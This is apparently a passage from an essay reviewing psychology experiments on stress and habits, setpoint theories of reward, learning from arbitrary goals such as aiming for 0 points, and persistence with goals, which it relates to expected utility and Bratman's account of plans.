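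Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with a different design in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*. They first taught 129 people a rule for turning the screen blue or orange by pressing one of two keys, depending on the picture shown. Half then went through a stressful procedure, such as a mock job interview in front of a jury. Next, everyone did 784 trials in which pressing one particular key for each picture won money or avoided a loss. When they went back to the colour rule, they were slower and made more mistakes when the rule required the other key. The training had therefore created habits, but these were no stronger in the stressed group. The data favoured no effect of stress by about five to one.

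This is better evidence against a general effect than the failed replications are, but it does not rule out an effect in some people or tasks. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports that stress made people less sensitive to devaluation without impairing their learning. Other studies have found the effect only in people with poor working memory (the ability to hold information in mind briefly) or a strong hormonal response to stress. The evidence therefore does not support a simple prediction that the stress of a threat meant to slow the worker down would strengthen her habits and keep her working at her practised speed.

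### Where rewards come from

In most of these experiments, the researchers assumed they knew what counted as a reward. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that a video game awards points, but nothing in nature does. An animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out what they are worth.

Juechems and Summerfield propose that animals compare their present state with several desired states, or setpoints, and that a reward is whatever reduces the distance to these setpoints. Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 4 units short of water. One way to measure its total distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.12. A unit of water reduces this by 0.96 and a unit of food by only 0.12, so the animal should drink. If it were 4 units short of both, a unit of each would reduce the distance by 1.41, while two units of food would reduce it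 by 1.18. They suggest that people also acquire setpoints for things like financial security and moral worth.

They present this as an alternative to maximising reward or expected utility. It is an alternative to maximising a reward that stays the same whatever state the animal is in. But if outcomes are described by the state they leave the animal in, utility can be defined as minus the distance, and the theory becomes expected utility with a particular utility function. The theory also predicts how the value of one thing will change as the agent gets more of another.

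### Learning from arbitrary goals

People can also treat something as a reward simply because someone has told them it is the goal. In an experiment by McDougle and colleagues, people learned either from points or from abstract images that counted as success on that trial only. Both produced similar responses in brain areas involved in reward, but people learned less well from the images.

In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins tried to find out why. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, a correct answer produced a "goal" image and a wrong one a "nongoal" image. One group of 90 people saw new goal and nongoal images on every trial, while another group of 93 saw the same two images throughout.

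*When 0 is good*, by Pan, Molinaro and Collins, went further by making 0 points the target. In half the blocks, the 90 participants had to aim for "+0", and "+1" meant they had chosen the wrong key. They had to learn the correct keys for either two or six pictures at a time. Guessing would give 33% correct in all these tasks.

| Goal | Correct with that goal | Correct when aiming for +1 |
|---|---|---|
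| New image on every trial (six pictures) | 65% | 79% |
| Same image throughout (six pictures) | 76% | 79% |
| 0 points, two pictures to learn | 83% | 90% |
| 0 points, six pictures to learn | 71% | 75% |

People learned well even when they had to aim for 0 instead of the usual 1. Across sets of two and six pictures, they were right 77% of the time when aiming for 0 and 83% when aiming for 1. The gap narrowed during each block, and by the tenth time they saw a picture, people aiming for 0 were right 94% of the time with two pictures and 85% with six.

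Working memory seems to explain much of why people did worse with goal images than with points in the first experiment. Keeping the same goal image reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 3. However, a familiar image may also become more attractive, so memory may not account for the whole reduction. People who did better on a separate memory test learned faster, but their scores did not predict the size of their gap. Participants also said that points felt more rewarding than goal images. Failure to recognise the goal explained little of the gap, since participants were very good at pressing an extra key to "collect" it.

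For the 0-point goal, Pan and colleagues fitted a model that combined working memory with a habit-like process, which strengthens whatever response a person makes to a picture, right or wrong. This model explained people's repetition of particular mistakes better than one in which they gradually learned from rewards. People relied less on working memory when 0 was the goal, but they did not forget faster, and the habit-like process worked just as well. Pan and colleagues suggest that holding on to an odd goal takes mental effort that would otherwise go into remembering the answers. If so, the gap might be bigger with six pictures than with two, but there was no sign of that. People learning six pictures may already have been relying less on working memory, which would leave less room for a further drop.

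These results count against any theory in which "+1" is always a better result than "+0". They fit the view that goals determine what counts as success, although the remaining gap suggests that old associations do not disappear when someone adopts a new goal. Expected utility can also accommodate the results, because a participant who wants to follow the instructions can value 0 in one block and 1 in the next. The points had no cash value, and participants received course credit or $12 an hour, so aiming for 0 cost them no money. The experiment would test the idea of a fixed currency more rigorously if each point were worth a dollar.

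### How far the influence of a goal extends

In a review, *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue that goals affect more than what a learner finds rewarding. They compare a skier looking for her friends with another trying to win a race. On the same slope, the two skiers notice different things, consider different movements and find different results satisfying.

The review cites evidence for each part of this. When people imagined using objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire, activity in parts of the brain reflected how useful an object was for the current goal, not just which object it was. The study of telic states in rats did not provide such evidence. Goals also change how people respond to value. When all the items in a set are good, people choose the best one faster but the worst one more slowly.

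The review treats choosing a goal as another decision based on value. For example, people return to goals at which they have succeeded, and adopt goals from others. A defender of expected utility could welcome this, because it means people choose among goals by a common measure of value. But if goals determine what people value, and value determines which goals they choose, the explanation can be circular. Molinaro and Collins admit this, and think the circularity may help explain habits and addiction.

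### Staying with a goal too long

People are slow to give up a goal once they have one. In one study in the review, people set out for one of two equally distant targets, and an apparently random disruption then moved them closer to the other. Switching was quickest, but they usually kept going to their original target.

*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) measured this tendency in a fishing game. On each turn, 30 participants saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer, and chose one to add to a net. They earned a reward only when the net was full. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so switching meant emptying it and starting again.

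Suppose a net holds 100 units and already contains 60 of crab. If the supply of crab falls to 5 a turn, filling the net will take another 8 turns. If the player can catch 25 octopus a turn, starting again with octopus will take 4 turns, so the player should switch. The 60 units matter because they reduce what is left to catch, not because the player worked for them.

Holton and colleagues compared the players with a model that simulated future offers and chose whatever was likely to fill the net soonest. Every player persisted longer than the model, and this bias grew as the net filled. The players' sensitivity to other offers also fell more than their sensitivity to a collapse in the supply of what they were collecting. In a separate task, they remembered the position of their current seafood's symbol better than the positions of the other two, although this could not help them in the game.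 Players with a larger difference in memory tended to persist more.

This resembles Bratman's filter, with an override that responds more readily to trouble with the current plan than to new opportunities. But the filter was too strict for the best performance in the game. Among 23 people with brain damage, the five with damage to a region behind the forehead persisted less. They filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of the same age. Five patients are too few to say much about the size of this benefit, but their behaviour was no more random than anyone else's, so careless switching does not seem to explain their success.

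### Why stubbornness might pay

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that persisting with a goal can be useful over a lifetime even if it loses points in a laboratory. They doubt that people persist only because they have already put in time or money. In an experiment they cite, children and adults chose between two goals before learning what each would require. Most then kept to their goal, though they had not yet put any time or money into it.

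The first explanation, which comes from Bratman, is that a settled goal saves thought. It also helps people coordinate. If someone decides in the morning to make lasagne, her housemate can pick up the pasta. People often stick to a goal but are flexible about how to reach it. If the usual shop has run out of pasta sheets, she may drive to another without considering a different dinner.

A goal can also protect her from temptation. Suppose she divides the value of a meal by one plus the number of hours she must wait for it. Lasagne worth 6 will be ready at seven in the evening, and she could have a takeaway worth 4 at six. At eight in the morning, the lasagne is worth 0.5 to her and the takeaway about 0.36. At six in the evening, the lasagne is worth 3 and the takeaway 4. If her goal keeps her from noticing the takeaway, she will act on her morning preference. This helps her only if the morning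 preference is the better one, which was also the difficulty with Bratman's pianist.

Finally, a concrete goal can motivate people when their real reasons are too abstract to guide them from moment to moment. Holton and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may play football to see friends and get exercise, but during the match they want to win. Trying to score is much easier than working out which pass will most benefit their health. But they may keep trying to win after an injury, when playing on no longer serves either of their original reasons.

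These are good reasons to persist to some degree, but they do not show that people persist the right amount. If they do, they should be more stubborn when information is hard to get, when they expect temptation, or when a goal's value is abstract. Holton and colleagues leave open whether they are. In the fishing game, each kind of seafood had a 10% chance of a large change on every turn, so at least one of the three changed sharply on about 27% of turns. As in Tileworld, persistence is less useful when conditions change fast, so the players may have brought to the game a habit that suits conditions that change more slowly.

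### From behaviour to rationality

A researcher needs to know what these learners were trying to do before calling any of them irrational. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that someone who is full may keep pressing for food because she is bored or thinks a high score will please the experimenter. Her presses look like a habit only if the researcher assumes that eating is her only goal. Researchers face the same problem when they infer people's goals from the insurance they buy.

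It helps to have a separate measure of the goal. In the 0-point experiment, participants pressed the extra key whenever they got the result they were aiming for. If someone reliably collects zeros and then presses a key she has already seen produce a 1, she is failing by her own standard. The fishing game has no such check, but the whole point was to fill nets, and it is hard to think of another goal that would make every player persist too long.

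Findings about behaviour can also affect what an agent ought to do, because they measure drawbacks that a theory might otherwise ignore. Suppose someone could do a familiar task with 83% accuracy, or an equally long one with a counterintuitive goal at 77%. If she is paid for each correct answer, the second task has to pay about 8% more per answer to be worth choosing (83/77 ≈ 1.08). The difference could shrink over time, because people aiming for 0 improved with practice. This calculation assumes that she cares only about pay. If she also wants the challenge of learning something strange, she could reasonably choose the second task for less, though her accuracy doesn't determine how much less.
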